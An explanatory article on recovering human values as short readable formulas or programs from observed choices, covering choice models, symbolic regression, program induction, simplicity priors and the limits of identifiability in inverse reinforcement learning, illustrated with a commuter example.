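# Recovering human values as short, readable programs from observed behavior

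## What is being recovered, and how success is judged

Value learning means inferring what people care about from what they do, such as the options they pick, the tasks they carry out, and the ratings they give. Economists have tied preferences to observed choices since the 1930s. AI researchers took up the problem because few people can write down everything a machine should aim for. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of driving, where a hand-written objective would need an exhaustive list of what matters on the road and a number for exactly how much more a pedestrian counts than a stop sign. Inferring such numbers by watching drivers looks easier.

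Most current systems store the inferred values in a neural network, whose internal numbers nobody can read as a statement about values. Two other techniques could instead return a rule short enough for people to inspect and dispute. Program induction searches for a computer program that reproduces given examples, and symbolic regression searches for a mathematical formula, both its structure and its constants, that fits data. A readable rule may still not be true of the person, and whether it is depends on what "values" means.

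### Preferences, values and rewards

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a comparative judgment that belongs to someone, as in "she prefers X to Y". Value is harder to define. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, treats a value as a psychological fact that pairs an outcome with a number for how good the person would judge it on encountering it. On this account, people can have values about things they have never thought of. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a bare preference carries no information beyond "better", whereas values such as honesty or health describe as well as evaluate, and give people the reasons from which they construct their preferences.

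Much of the field skips this distinction. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a proxy for them, and 87% relied on some form of utility maximization. The sample probably overrepresents such papers because the search started from four well-known papers on training with human feedback. Pairs of annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value. Even with generous allowance for both problems, skipping the distinction is widespread.

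A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. It can represent a person's preferences only if they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Real people can fail both conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates incomplete preferences with someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

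Behavior that unfolds over time needs more machinery. The usual framework is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward function R gives each state, action or outcome a number saying how good it is for the agent. A policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The agent's total, called the return, is

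G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

and an optimal policy makes the expected return as large as possible. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) spells out the standard assumption: in that paper's terms, the reward function describes what the agent prefers and the policy describes what the agent does.

If a driver turns left at the church every morning to keep the drive short, the left turn is part of the policy and the wish for a short drive is part of the reward. When the council digs up the road, the policy no longer works, but the reward can still be used to find the best detour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who described inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" for similar reasons. However, a reward attached to single steps cannot easily express a wish that spans many steps, such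 as keeping a promise, unless the description of each state includes the relevant history.

### From behavior to a score

Researchers infer values from one-off choices, demonstrations and pairwise ratings. In a one-off choice, a person picks among options with stated attributes, such as two gambles or two ways of getting to work. A demonstration is a whole run of states and actions, such as a drive across town. Inferring a reward function from such behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning. In a pairwise rating, a person compares two items, often chatbot answers, and marks the better one. Raters do not bear the consequences of either answer, and they work under instructions and time pressure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may rate a confident answer highly even when it is wrong.

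*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that one scheme covers all of these by treating each piece of behavior as a choice from a set of options. For a rating, the set contains the two items on the screen. For a demonstration, it contains every course of action the person could have taken instead. The researcher has to guess this second set, and a wrong guess distorts the inference, but a demonstration provides more information per observation. In the paper's toy example, a robot crosses a room with a rug in it. The robot learns only about the rug from a comparison between two paths that both reach the goal, while from a single demonstration it also learns that the goal is worth reaching. Work on robot teaching such as *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this scheme.

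To get from choices to numbers, one has to assume a choice rule, a link from values to behavior. The most common is softmax, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) = exp(β·u(c)) / Σ exp(β·u(c′))

Here u(c) is the utility of option c (for a demonstration, its return), and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The parameter β says how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option wins almost every time. With two options, and with β absorbed into the units of u, the rule becomes the Bradley-Terry formula:

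P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(u(B) − u(A)))

When two options have equal utilities, the probability of choosing either one is 50%. If one option leads by one unit, the probability of choosing it is 73%, and if it leads by three, the probability is 95%. Only differences matter, so adding 100 to every utility changes nothing. Doubling every utility does change the probabilities, so using the formula means inferring strength of preference from how consistently people choose. If people choose inconsistently for reasons other than weak preference, the inferred strengths are wrong.

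There are decent arguments for softmax. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the distribution that assumes the least about someone whose choices are, on average, within a fixed distance of the best. One known oddity is that the odds between two options never depend on what else is available. That is implausible when a new option nearly duplicates an old one, since a second bus line along the same street should take most of its riders from the first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues press the more serious objection that human departures from the best choice are systematic. People react to framing and to losses in predictable directions, which random noise around the optimum does not describe.

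### One commuter, three models

Suppose a commuter chooses between trips described by cost in dollars and time in minutes. She prefers (2,40) to (6,30), (6,30) to (2,60), and (1,35) to (9,20). One model of her is a formula:

u = −dollars − 0.25 × minutes

This model scores the trip she chose higher in all three pairs, with −12 against −13.5 in the first, −13.5 against −17 in the second, and −9.75 against −14 in the third. Another model is a small program: choose the cheaper trip unless it takes over 20 minutes longer. It also predicts all three choices correctly. The cheaper trip takes 10 minutes longer in the first pair and 15 in the third, and she chooses it both times. In the second pair it takes 30 minutes longer, and she chooses the other trip.

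The formula and the program disagree when she has to choose between (2,45) and (3,30). The formula scores the three-dollar trip higher, at −10.5 against −13.25, which gives it a 94% chance of being chosen under Bradley-Terry. The program picks the two-dollar trip, because 15 extra minutes is within its limit. They disagree for any constants that fit the three original choices. Any price per minute between about 13 and 40 cents fits those choices and gives (3,30) the higher score, while the program picks (2,45) with every time limit that fits, from 15 minutes up to just under 30.

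A neural reward model is a third way to store the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual method for text: engineers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single score. They then adjust the network to maximize the probability of the observed preferences under the Bradley-Terry formula, where each pair adds a penalty of −log P(preferred over rejected). The target is human preference as expressed in the data; the true reward is unobserved, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states. A small network of the same kind could score commutes.

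| | Formula | Program | Neural reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it holds for the commuter | A price of 25 cents a minute | A preference for cheap trips with a 20-minute limit | Many numerical weights |
| (2,45) or (3,30)? | (3,30) | (2,45) | Either, depending on the training |
| Can its preferences run in a circle? | No | Yes | No |

Under the program in the last row, (1,60) beats (2,45), and (2,45) beats (3,30), because each cheaper trip takes only 15 minutes longer. But (3,30) beats (1,60), because the gap is 30 minutes. No utility function can represent this cycle. Neither can a neural reward model of any size that scores each trip on its own, because its scores always put the trips in a single order. A program can therefore describe choices that the standard model rules out, which is an advantage if people choose this way.

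### Four tests

Fitting the observed choices is the easiest test to pass. The formula and the program both fit the three choices, and so would countless others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention the degenerate case of a utility function that gives a score of one only to the exact sequence of actions a person took. Such a function fits those actions perfectly but explains nothing.

Generalization means accuracy on people, options or environments not used in the fitting. The question about (2,45) and (3,30) is a small test of this. De Font-Reaulx gives a harder example. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had occasion to show it, so a system that learns only from his behavior must infer this value from other things he cares about.

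In ACCESS Magazine (2002), the economist Daniel McFadden describes a well-known test from the 1970s with real commuters. Before the BART rail system opened in the San Francisco area, his team surveyed travelers and fitted multinomial logit models, the economists' version of softmax. The team predicted that BART would get 6.3% of work trips, and its actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. The official forecast, loosely based on an older kind of model, was about 15%. The team's models had generalized to an option that did not exist when the data were collected. But part of their accuracy on BART came from errors that happened to offset each other, and McFadden says the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons." It overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport. It also overestimated bus use (14.9% against an actual 12.2%) and underestimated driving alone (55.8% against 59.9%).

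A rule is faithful if it states what drives the choices rather than merely predicting them, and this success did not fully meet that test. Suppose the commuter takes (3,30). That refutes the program, but it does not show that she prices her time at 25 cents a minute. She may have to drop a child at nursery, and so reject any trip of 45 minutes or more and take the cheapest of the rest. This deadline rule also matches all four choices. Asking her to choose between (1,44) and (2,30) would distinguish it from the formula, though other rival rules would remain. A more direct check is to change the suspected cause. If the nursery starts to open an hour earlier, her choices should shift under the deadline rule but not under a fixed price per minute.

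A rule is readable if the people who have to use it can understand and dispute it. The commuter can see that 25 cents a minute is $15 an hour and object that her time is worth more, which she could not do with a list of network weights. An explicit rule is not automatically readable, though. A formula with forty terms is too long to follow, and a short one may use terms that are hard to define. To apply "twice helpfulness plus honesty", someone has to say what counts as helpful, which, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, involves estimating another person's goals and judging whether the action served them. This favors programs over weighted sums, since a program can spell out such a computation. Readability is also no evidence that a rule is faithful, and if anything it makes a false account easier to believe.

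A rule can predict behavior well without stating a value, because behavior also reflects habits, beliefs and mistakes. On February 5 and 6, 2014, a strike closed 171 of London's 270 Underground stations for at least part of the time. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, followed regular commuters through their travel-card records and estimated that a significant fraction had not been on their best route. The closures made people try alternatives, and some never went back. The effect was stronger where the Underground map distorts distances more. A utility function fitted to the January records would have included a preference for the old route, when many of these commuters had just not found a better one. This interpretation assumes that people kept their new routes because they were better. Habit could also explain why they stayed, but two days is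 a short time to form one.

The planner is the procedure, biases included, that turns a person's values into actions. Behavior shows only what the values and the planner produce together. A shopper who picks up a can of anchovies may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have misread the label. Telling these cases apart requires assumptions or evidence beyond the choice. A ranking also leaves out the reasons behind a person's values. In de Font-Reaulx's example, a woman gets a flu shot because she wants to avoid the flu. A utility function can rank "vaccinated" above "unvaccinated", but it can't record that reason, so it doesn't show that the shot would be worth almost nothing to her if she were already immune.

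If the commuter really does apply the 20-minute limit in her head every morning, the program is fully faithful to her reasoning. But if she is shown the circular choices the limit leads to, she may well call it a shortcut for busy mornings and say she cares about money and time. In that case, the program has correctly described her planner but has not recovered her values.

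## How programs and formulas are searched for

To find the commuter's formula or her 20-minute program from her choices alone, a computer needs a set of building blocks (such as "dollars", "minutes", plus and times), a score for how well a candidate fits those choices, and a way of deciding which candidates to try. Deciding what to try is the hard part, because the number of candidates grows so fast with length. In *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2024) counted the distinct formulas that six operations can build from a single variable and adjustable constants. They found 80,407 with up to 10 symbols and 1,083,803 with up to 12.

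### Genetic programming

The most common approach to symbolic regression breeds formulas, by analogy with natural selection. The software stores each formula as a tree. Take the commuter's formula with its signs flipped, so that lower is better, and with the price per minute left open as p:

cost = dollars + p × minutes

The plus sign sits at the top, with "dollars" on one branch and the times sign on the other, and p and "minutes" hang below the times sign. That makes five nodes. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes how PySR, an open-source program, searches through such trees:

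1. PySR fills several populations with small random formulas, by default 40 populations of 1,000.
2. It draws a few formulas at random from one population and usually picks the best-scoring one.
3. It copies the winner and changes the copy. A mutation alters one part at random, for example by turning "times" into "plus". A crossover swaps branches between two formulas.
4. The new formula takes the place of the oldest one in the population. Dropping the oldest rather than the worst keeps the population from settling on one idea too early.
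5. After many such rounds, PySR simplifies the formulas and fits their constants with a standard numerical optimizer.
6. It records the most accurate formula so far at each size, moves some formulas between populations and starts again.

Suppose another formula in the population contains the branch max(minutes − 30, 0), which counts only the minutes beyond 30. A crossover could put that branch where "minutes" stood:

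cost = dollars + p × max(minutes − 30, 0)

This is a new hypothesis about the commuter, that she doesn't mind the first half hour. Fitting the constants matters because a formula with a good structure can predict badly if its constant is wrong. With the constant at $2 a minute, the five-node formula gets two of her three original choices wrong and selection would probably discard it, but at 25 cents a minute it gets all three right.

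At 25 cents, the half-hour formula also predicts her choices correctly. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the half-hour formula gives her first two choices the same probabilities as the simpler one does, but it gives the third 99.9% instead of 98.6%. It fits slightly better but has nine nodes instead of five. Neither formula beats the other on both fit and simplicity, so both can be on the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both.

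Hong, Fan and Wang (2026), in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, adapted this method to human choices between risky options. They measured fit by the likelihood of the choices under softmax and complexity by the number of nodes, and searched for the whole frontier at once. Their trees also store each gamble's payoffs as one list and its probabilities as another, so a formula can multiply the two lists in a single step. Ordinary software would split the lists into separate numbers, and the search would then have to find which numbers belong together.

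The user still has to choose a formula from the frontier. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, objects that the frontier gives no rule for how much an extra node must improve accuracy to be worth including, and that a different definition of complexity would put different formulas on it. De França and Kronberger (2025), in *rEGGression*, add that the frontier leaves out formulas that only just miss it. This matters for recovering values because formulas with nearly equal scores can imply different things about what a person cares about. For example, the five-node formula implies that the commuter would pay to cut a trip from 25 minutes to 10, while the half-hour formula implies that she would not.

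### What NP-hardness does and does not rule out

Virgolin and Pissis (2022) proved in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* that finding the best-fitting formula is NP-hard. If a method could always find that formula in polynomial time, every problem in NP could be solved in polynomial time, including many for which no such method is known.

Virgolin and Pissis's proof turns a known hard puzzle into a regression problem. The puzzle is to decide whether some whole numbers, say 6, 9 and 20, can add up to a target, with repeats allowed. The proof makes 6, 9 and 20 the three inputs of a single data point, makes the target its output, and allows formulas to use only addition. A formula with zero error then exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. For a target of 44, the formula x₁ + x₁ + x₁ + x₁ + x₃ works, but no formula works for 43. The puzzle is easy with three small numbers, but no known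 method stays fast as the numbers grow in size and quantity. Allowing arbitrary constants does not make the problem easier, because the proof adds a second data point made entirely of zeros, which forces any added constant to be zero. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) argues that such sums are too simple to represent real formulas, and offers a second proof that covers nested expressions such as sin(x² + 2x³).

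The theorem is about guaranteeing the exact best fit on every possible dataset, so it does not show that a typical set of commuting choices is hard to fit, or that a quick search will end far from the best formula. It also concerns only the fit to the data at hand, so even a perfect solver could return a formula that generalizes badly. The theorem puts no cap on length, but a rule that people can read has to be short. With a low enough cap, a computer can try every formula. Desmond's exhaustive method does this for formulas of up to about 10 nodes in roughly 200 hours of processor time. Even with much more computing power, it could handle only about one more node. The commuter's formula is short enough for this kind of search, but a rule that weighs a dozen attributes is too long.

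Popular search methods miss good formulas even in spaces small enough to list in full. Kronberger and colleagues listed every formula up to a given length for two physics datasets, one on water flow in rough pipes and one on the motion of galaxies. They then ran genetic programming 50 times for each dataset and length limit. At limits of 10 and 12 nodes, no run found the best formula. Only 10 to 20% of the formulas that a run tried were new, and on the pipe data about half were equivalent to a constant. Operon, one of the strongest genetic programming systems, did little better on the pipe data.

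The misses were not always large. On the pipe data with 12 nodes, Operon reached a squared error of 0.00168, compared with the best possible 0.00146. Genetic programming also needed less computation overall, because the exhaustive search uses far more to fit each formula's constants. Still, a search through the commuter's choices that never returns the nursery deadline is only weak evidence that she has none. Running the search many times helps, and so does checking that it can recover a planted rule from simulated choices.

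### Language models as editors

Most random mutations are useless because they are made without any information about what the symbols mean. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) replaces random mutation with a language model. Its system, FunSearch, pairs a model that writes code with an evaluator that runs the code and scores it. The evaluator is essential because language models also produce plausible code that is wrong.

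AlphaEvolve, a later system from Google DeepMind, works similarly, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its workflow. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and the evaluator. The system puts earlier programs from a database into a prompt and asks the language model for a modification. It runs and scores the result, and adds it to the database if it ranks high enough. To keep the database varied, the system can maintain separate populations or keep good programs of different lengths. Mutation and crossover take a new form here. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes a mutation as an edit to one parent program after the model has reasoned about it, and a crossover as a combination of ideas from two or more parents.

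For the commuter, the starting program could be "take the cheaper trip", and the evaluator could compute the likelihood of her recorded choices. The prompt could include the choices that the program predicts worst, as in Hong and colleagues' prompts. A language model might well add a time limit in a single edit if the prompt showed that she once paid four dollars more to save 30 minutes. Genetic programming would have to find the condition, the comparison and the number separately by chance. GRACE, which infers reward functions as code from demonstrations, uses this kind of search with a language model.

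It is less clear that the evolutionary part of these systems helps. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared elaborate systems with two simpler methods. One asks the language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other generates a batch, then shows the model some of the programs that ran successfully and asks for another batch. With equal budgets, at least one of the simpler methods matched or beat the elaborate system in every setting. In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) say that these searches are expensive and their results vary from run to run, which they try to fix by asking for several different candidates in each call. Anyone who reports a value recovered in this way should therefore report several runs and a plain-sampling baseline.

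A language model also brings in a prior that nobody has written down. If a dataset's columns are labeled "cost" and "minutes", the model is likely to propose a price on time before it has seen any choices. This helps a lot when data are scarce and the person is typical, but if she is atypical, the search may keep proposing formulas that fit typical commuters and not her.

### Grammars as priors

Bayesian program induction makes the prior explicit. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a program π given data d is

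P(π | d) ∝ P(d | π) × P(π)

The prior P(π) usually comes from a grammar, a set of rules for building programs at random. A small grammar for the commuter could produce "take the cheaper trip" with probability 0.4, "take the faster trip" with probability 0.4, and "if the time gap exceeds N minutes, use one rule, otherwise another" with probability 0.2. It would choose N with equal probability from the twelve values 5, 10, …, 60, and draw the two inner rules from the same grammar. The 20-minute program then has a prior probability of 0.2 × 1/12 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.0027.

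The likelihood P(d | π) measures how well a program predicts the choices. This example assumes that she follows her rule 90% of the time. Limits of 15, 20 and 25 minutes each predict all three of her original choices, so each has a likelihood of 0.9³ = 0.729. "Take the cheaper trip" gets one choice wrong, so its likelihood is 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.081. Before any choices were observed, it was 50 times as probable as the three limits together, and after three choices it is still 5.6 times as probable. Three more choices in the same pattern would make the limits together 1.6 times as probable as "Take the cheaper trip".

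Real grammars generate far too many programs to list, so researchers use sampling. A common sampler starts from one program and regrows a random part of it from the grammar. It accepts the new version if that raises the posterior probability, and otherwise accepts it only some of the time, with a correction for how likely the grammar was to propose it. Over a long enough run, it visits each program roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. The result is a weighted collection of programs, which shows where the data leave uncertainty. The sampler can get stuck on a mediocre program, though, if every small change makes it worse.

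In *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) studied programs for a robot with five basic actions, which allow about 3.8 trillion action sequences of length 18. They first searched for short sequences that solve the task, then generated compact programs for those sequences. They computed probabilities only within this collection of programs, ignoring all others.

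### Sketches

People often know the outline of a rule but not its numbers. They can then write a sketch, a partial program with holes, and use the data to fill the holes. For example, "Take the cheaper trip unless it takes over ? minutes longer" is a sketch with one hole, and the commuter's choices narrow the missing number to a range.

Zhou and Li (2021), in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, applied this to reward functions. In one task, an agent on an 8-by-8 grid must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Their sketch lists the events that matter, such as unlocking the door or dropping the key, and leaves five numbers unspecified. If the reward for picking up the key outweighs the penalty for dropping it, the agent can collect reward forever by repeating the two actions. So the designer also writes constraints, for example that no event may earn more than reaching the goal.

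Demonstrations do not show the rewards, so Zhou and Li fill the holes indirectly. Their method proposes values for the holes and generates behavior that is close to optimal under the resulting reward function. They train a second model, the discriminator, to distinguish this behavior from the expert's. The method then shifts toward values that make the discriminator misclassify it.

A sketch makes the search far smaller and lets people influence what the rule may contain. But the data can only fill the sketch's holes. If the sketch has no place for a deadline, observing more choices will never reveal the commuter's nursery deadline, and the fitted program will look just as tidy without it.

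### Measures of simplicity

All of these methods prefer simple candidates, but how they measure simplicity can change the result. The usual measure is node count, which is easy to compute but treats a plus sign and a nested exponential as equally simple. PySR lets users set their own complexity scores, and Cranmer argues that the simplest expression is the one its user finds easiest to interpret. For example, a special function that is routine in particle physics may confuse someone who studies fluids.

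The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, counts fitted constants instead:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of fitted constants, n the number of observations and L the highest likelihood the formula can reach. A lower BIC is better. With 100 observed choices, an extra constant lowers the BIC only if it raises ln L by more than about 2.3. BIC ignores a formula's structure, so dollars + p × minutes gets the same penalty as any other formula with one constant, however contorted.

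Maurice Halstead proposed Halstead effort in the 1970s as a software engineering estimate of the work it takes to understand a program. It multiplies a program's volume by its difficulty. Volume is the total number of symbols times log₂ of the number of distinct symbols. Difficulty is half the number of distinct operators, times the average number of times each operand appears. Effort therefore rises much faster than length when a program uses many different operations. Like node count, it is based on counting symbols and does not measure whether people understand them, though it seems closer to readability.

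Description length measures both a program and its errors in bits. It adds the bits needed to write down the program to those needed to encode the data with the program's help. In Desmond's version, a formula with k nodes drawn from n distinct symbols takes k log₂ n bits, plus bits for its constants. More data justify recording the constants more precisely, so the number of bits they need grows slowly with sample size, much like the penalty in BIC.

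| Measure | dollars + 0.25 × minutes | dollars + 0.25 × max(minutes − 30, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Node count | 5 | 9 |
| BIC penalty at 100 choices | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Halstead effort | 11.6 | 57.1 |
| Description length, structure only | 11.6 bits | 27 bits |

All four measures rank the formulas the same way, but the half-hour formula is 1.8 times as complex by node count and almost five times as complex by Halstead effort. A search that weighs complexity against fit could easily keep the half-hour formula under one measure and reject it under the other.

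Description length also determines how much evidence a more complex rule needs. Suppose a 20-bit program gives each observed choice a probability of 0.8, and a 45-bit program gives each a probability of 0.9. Encoding a choice takes −log₂ of its probability in bits, which is 0.322 bits under the short program and 0.152 under the long one.

| Choices observed | 20-bit program | 45-bit program |
|---|---|---|
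| 100 | 52 bits | 60 bits |
| 1,000 | 342 bits | 197 bits |

The long program saves 0.17 bits per choice, so it makes up its extra 25 bits after about 147 choices. With fewer choices, the short program has the lower total, even though it predicts worse. Description length amounts to a Bayesian prior under which each extra bit halves a program's probability, so the short program's 8-bit lead at 100 choices means odds of about 256 to 1 in its favor. Those are high odds, considering that they depend on the code chosen to measure program length.

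The code that determines a program's length in bits is partly arbitrary. If the programming language had a ready-made command for something that the 45-bit program spells out, and this cut the program to 30 bits, the order would flip after 59 choices instead of 147. Limited data make the problem worse. Desmond reports a test on simulated galaxy data generated from a known law. The formulas with the shortest description lengths mostly lacked that law's behavior at low accelerations, because the data did not extend far enough to show it. A person's recorded choices can likewise leave out the situations that would reveal some of their values.

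### Is shortness the right prior for people?

The shortest description of the data can be implausible. When Desmond searched for a formula describing the early expansion of the universe, the shortest description was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), which is unlikely to follow from any sensible theory. A prior trained on formulas from the physics literature gave more reasonable results. A similar prior could work for human choices, but it might favor formulas that psychologists have already proposed.

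Correa and colleagues tested directly whether people prefer short programs, using Lightbot, a game in which players write a program that walks a robot around a grid to switch on lights. Players can store a sequence of instructions as a subroutine and call it repeatedly. The analysis covered 171 people with little or no programming training, who each faced ten puzzles and earned more for shorter programs. In one puzzle, 59 people wrote a 13-instruction program that used a single subroutine three times. Only one wrote an equally long program that used its subroutine twice, though it needed only 15 steps instead of 18. In another puzzle, 19 people wrote a 16-instruction program built around one much-used subroutine, and so earned less than the three who found a 15-instruction program that produced the same movements.

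The researchers then fitted several priors to all the programs. A prior based only on program length had a BIC of 33,582. A prior under which each call to a subroutine makes further calls to it more likely had a BIC of 26,987, far better even after the penalty for its two extra constants. Before fitting, the team had rewritten 13% of the programs to use subroutines wherever possible, which may have inflated reuse a little. The payment for short programs had the opposite effect, if anything.

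This result is evidence against instruction count more than against description length in general. Any prior defines a code in which more probable programs get shorter descriptions. In the reuse prior's code, with the illustrative settings Correa and colleagues chose, the program that 59 people wrote takes 46.1 bits and the one that a single person wrote takes 47.9. So people may well prefer short programs, if length is measured in a language where repeating a familiar part adds few bits.

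*Human Priors in Hierarchical Program Induction* (Ho, Sanborn and colleagues, 2018) examines how people interpret someone else's behavior, a task related to value learning. Its 77 participants watched a robot solve a puzzle and tried to reconstruct its program, with a bonus for getting close. Their reconstructions were longer than randomly sampled programs that produced the same movements, with less nesting and fewer but longer subroutines. A prior based on length alone did not distinguish human programs from random ones in any of five tests, while a prior with twelve structural features did in all five. These results suggest that the shortest program may not be the one people find most natural to read. They do not show that people are indifferent to unnecessary code, because the random sample excluded programs with pointless subroutines.

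Both experiments concern programs for a robot, and nobody knows whether the rules behind people's choices have the same structure. If they do, a search should favor programs that apply one test in many places, such as a single limit on waiting that the commuter uses for trains, queues and phone calls. Until someone checks this against real choices, it makes sense to run a search under more than one prior and to distrust a rule that ranks first under only one.

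## What unlimited behavioral data can and cannot pin down

More observed trips would distinguish between some of the commuter's rival formulas but not others. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely, assuming the choice rule is right. One-off choices make utilities nearly identifiable. Under Bradley-Terry, the log odds of choosing trip A over trip B equal u(A) − u(B), so the exact choice frequencies for every pair of trips would reveal every utility up to an added constant. Behavior over time is harder to interpret because people take some steps for their own sake and others for what they lead to, and the two can look the same from outside.

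### Constant rewards and other empty explanations

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out the most extreme case in their 2000 paper. If every state pays the same reward, every policy is optimal, so a constant reward explains anything a person does. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the underlying theorem for a person who always acts optimally. A policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every action a,

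(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_π and P_a give the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward from each state onward, so the inequality requires that action a never leads to better states, on average, than the policy does. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies this for any policy in any environment, so no number of experiments can rule it out.

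Other solutions are almost as uninformative. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions a reward that is positive for the observed action in each state and zero for any other action, much like the degenerate utility function that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe.

### What softmax choices add

Constant rewards drop out if people choose by softmax, because someone with a constant reward would pick all actions equally often. The frequency of each action now shows how much better it is than the alternatives. With β absorbed into the units, Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

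log(π(a|s) / π(a′|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and Q(s,a) is the reward for taking that action plus the discounted value of whatever follows. The data reveal the differences in Q. They do not reveal how much of each difference comes from the immediate reward and how much from the future.

A simple count shows how much stays open. With 25 states and 5 actions there are 125 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the data supply only 100 independent numbers, and 25 remain free, one per state. Cao and colleagues prove that these can take any values. Pick any function v that says how good each state is, and exactly one reward function produces both v and the observed policy:

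R(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

Setting v to zero everywhere gives R = log π. Rawat and Rust use this reward as a cautionary example because it always fits the behavior perfectly but generally differs from the true reward. For the driver who turns left at the church, it would reward the left turn itself, not the short drive.

As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, no algorithm can tell the two rewards apart using only these data, because the data have the same distribution under both. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite sets of states and actions to much more general spaces.

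### Potential shaping

The free numbers enter the reward through a transformation called potential shaping:

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state, except that states where an episode ends must have zero potential. Arriving in a state adds its discounted potential to the reward, and leaving the state subtracts its potential. Along any route these terms cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every route from that state.

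Suppose a woman at home (S) can take a bus to an interchange (M) and then another to the beach (G), with a reward of 10 on the last step. She can instead walk straight to a park (T) for a reward of 3. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is 5 at the interchange and 0 everywhere else.

| Step | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Home to interchange | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Interchange to beach | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = 5 |
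| Home to park | 3 | 3 |
| Whole beach trip | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 |

The beach trip is worth 9 and the park 3 under both rewards, so under softmax with β = 1 she takes the beach trip 99.8% of the time in either case. But under R she cares about the beach and puts up with the interchange, while under R′ she likes reaching the interchange for its own sake.

The difference matters when the second bus stops running and the trip ends at the interchange. Under R, the interchange is now worth 0, so she goes to the park. Under R′, reaching the interchange is still worth 4.5, more than the park's 3, so she goes to the interchange.

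This reversal depends on the trip ending at the interchange. Potentials should be zero wherever an episode ends, but the interchange was not an end point when the data were collected, so R′ still has a potential of 5 built into it there. The analyst has only the finished numbers and so cannot identify the potential and reset it to zero. If the traveler instead had to wait at the interchange forever, and the same formula scored the waiting, each step would carry a penalty of 0.5. The discounted penalties would cancel the 4.5 exactly, and she would choose the park under R′ as well.

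Many models attach rewards to a state and an action, which makes the problem more general. R′ assigns 4.5 to boarding the bus because the bus used to lead to the interchange. If the bus company diverts the bus to an empty parking lot, R′ still assigns 4.5 to boarding. Rawat and Rust note that such rewards predict identical behavior under the old transition probabilities but can predict different behavior under new ones.

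### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies which changes to a reward function would go undetected with unlimited data of each kind. In the comparisons, a judge picks the better of two courses of action. "Noisy" means that the judge follows the softmax rule.

| Unlimited data | What stays open |
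|---|---|
| Optimal behavior, with every optimal action shown | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Softmax behavior | Potential shaping, and redistribution among an action's possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole courses of action from the start | Potential shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only rewards for impossible steps |
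| Noise-free comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible steps and the scale of the reward, and in some environments more |

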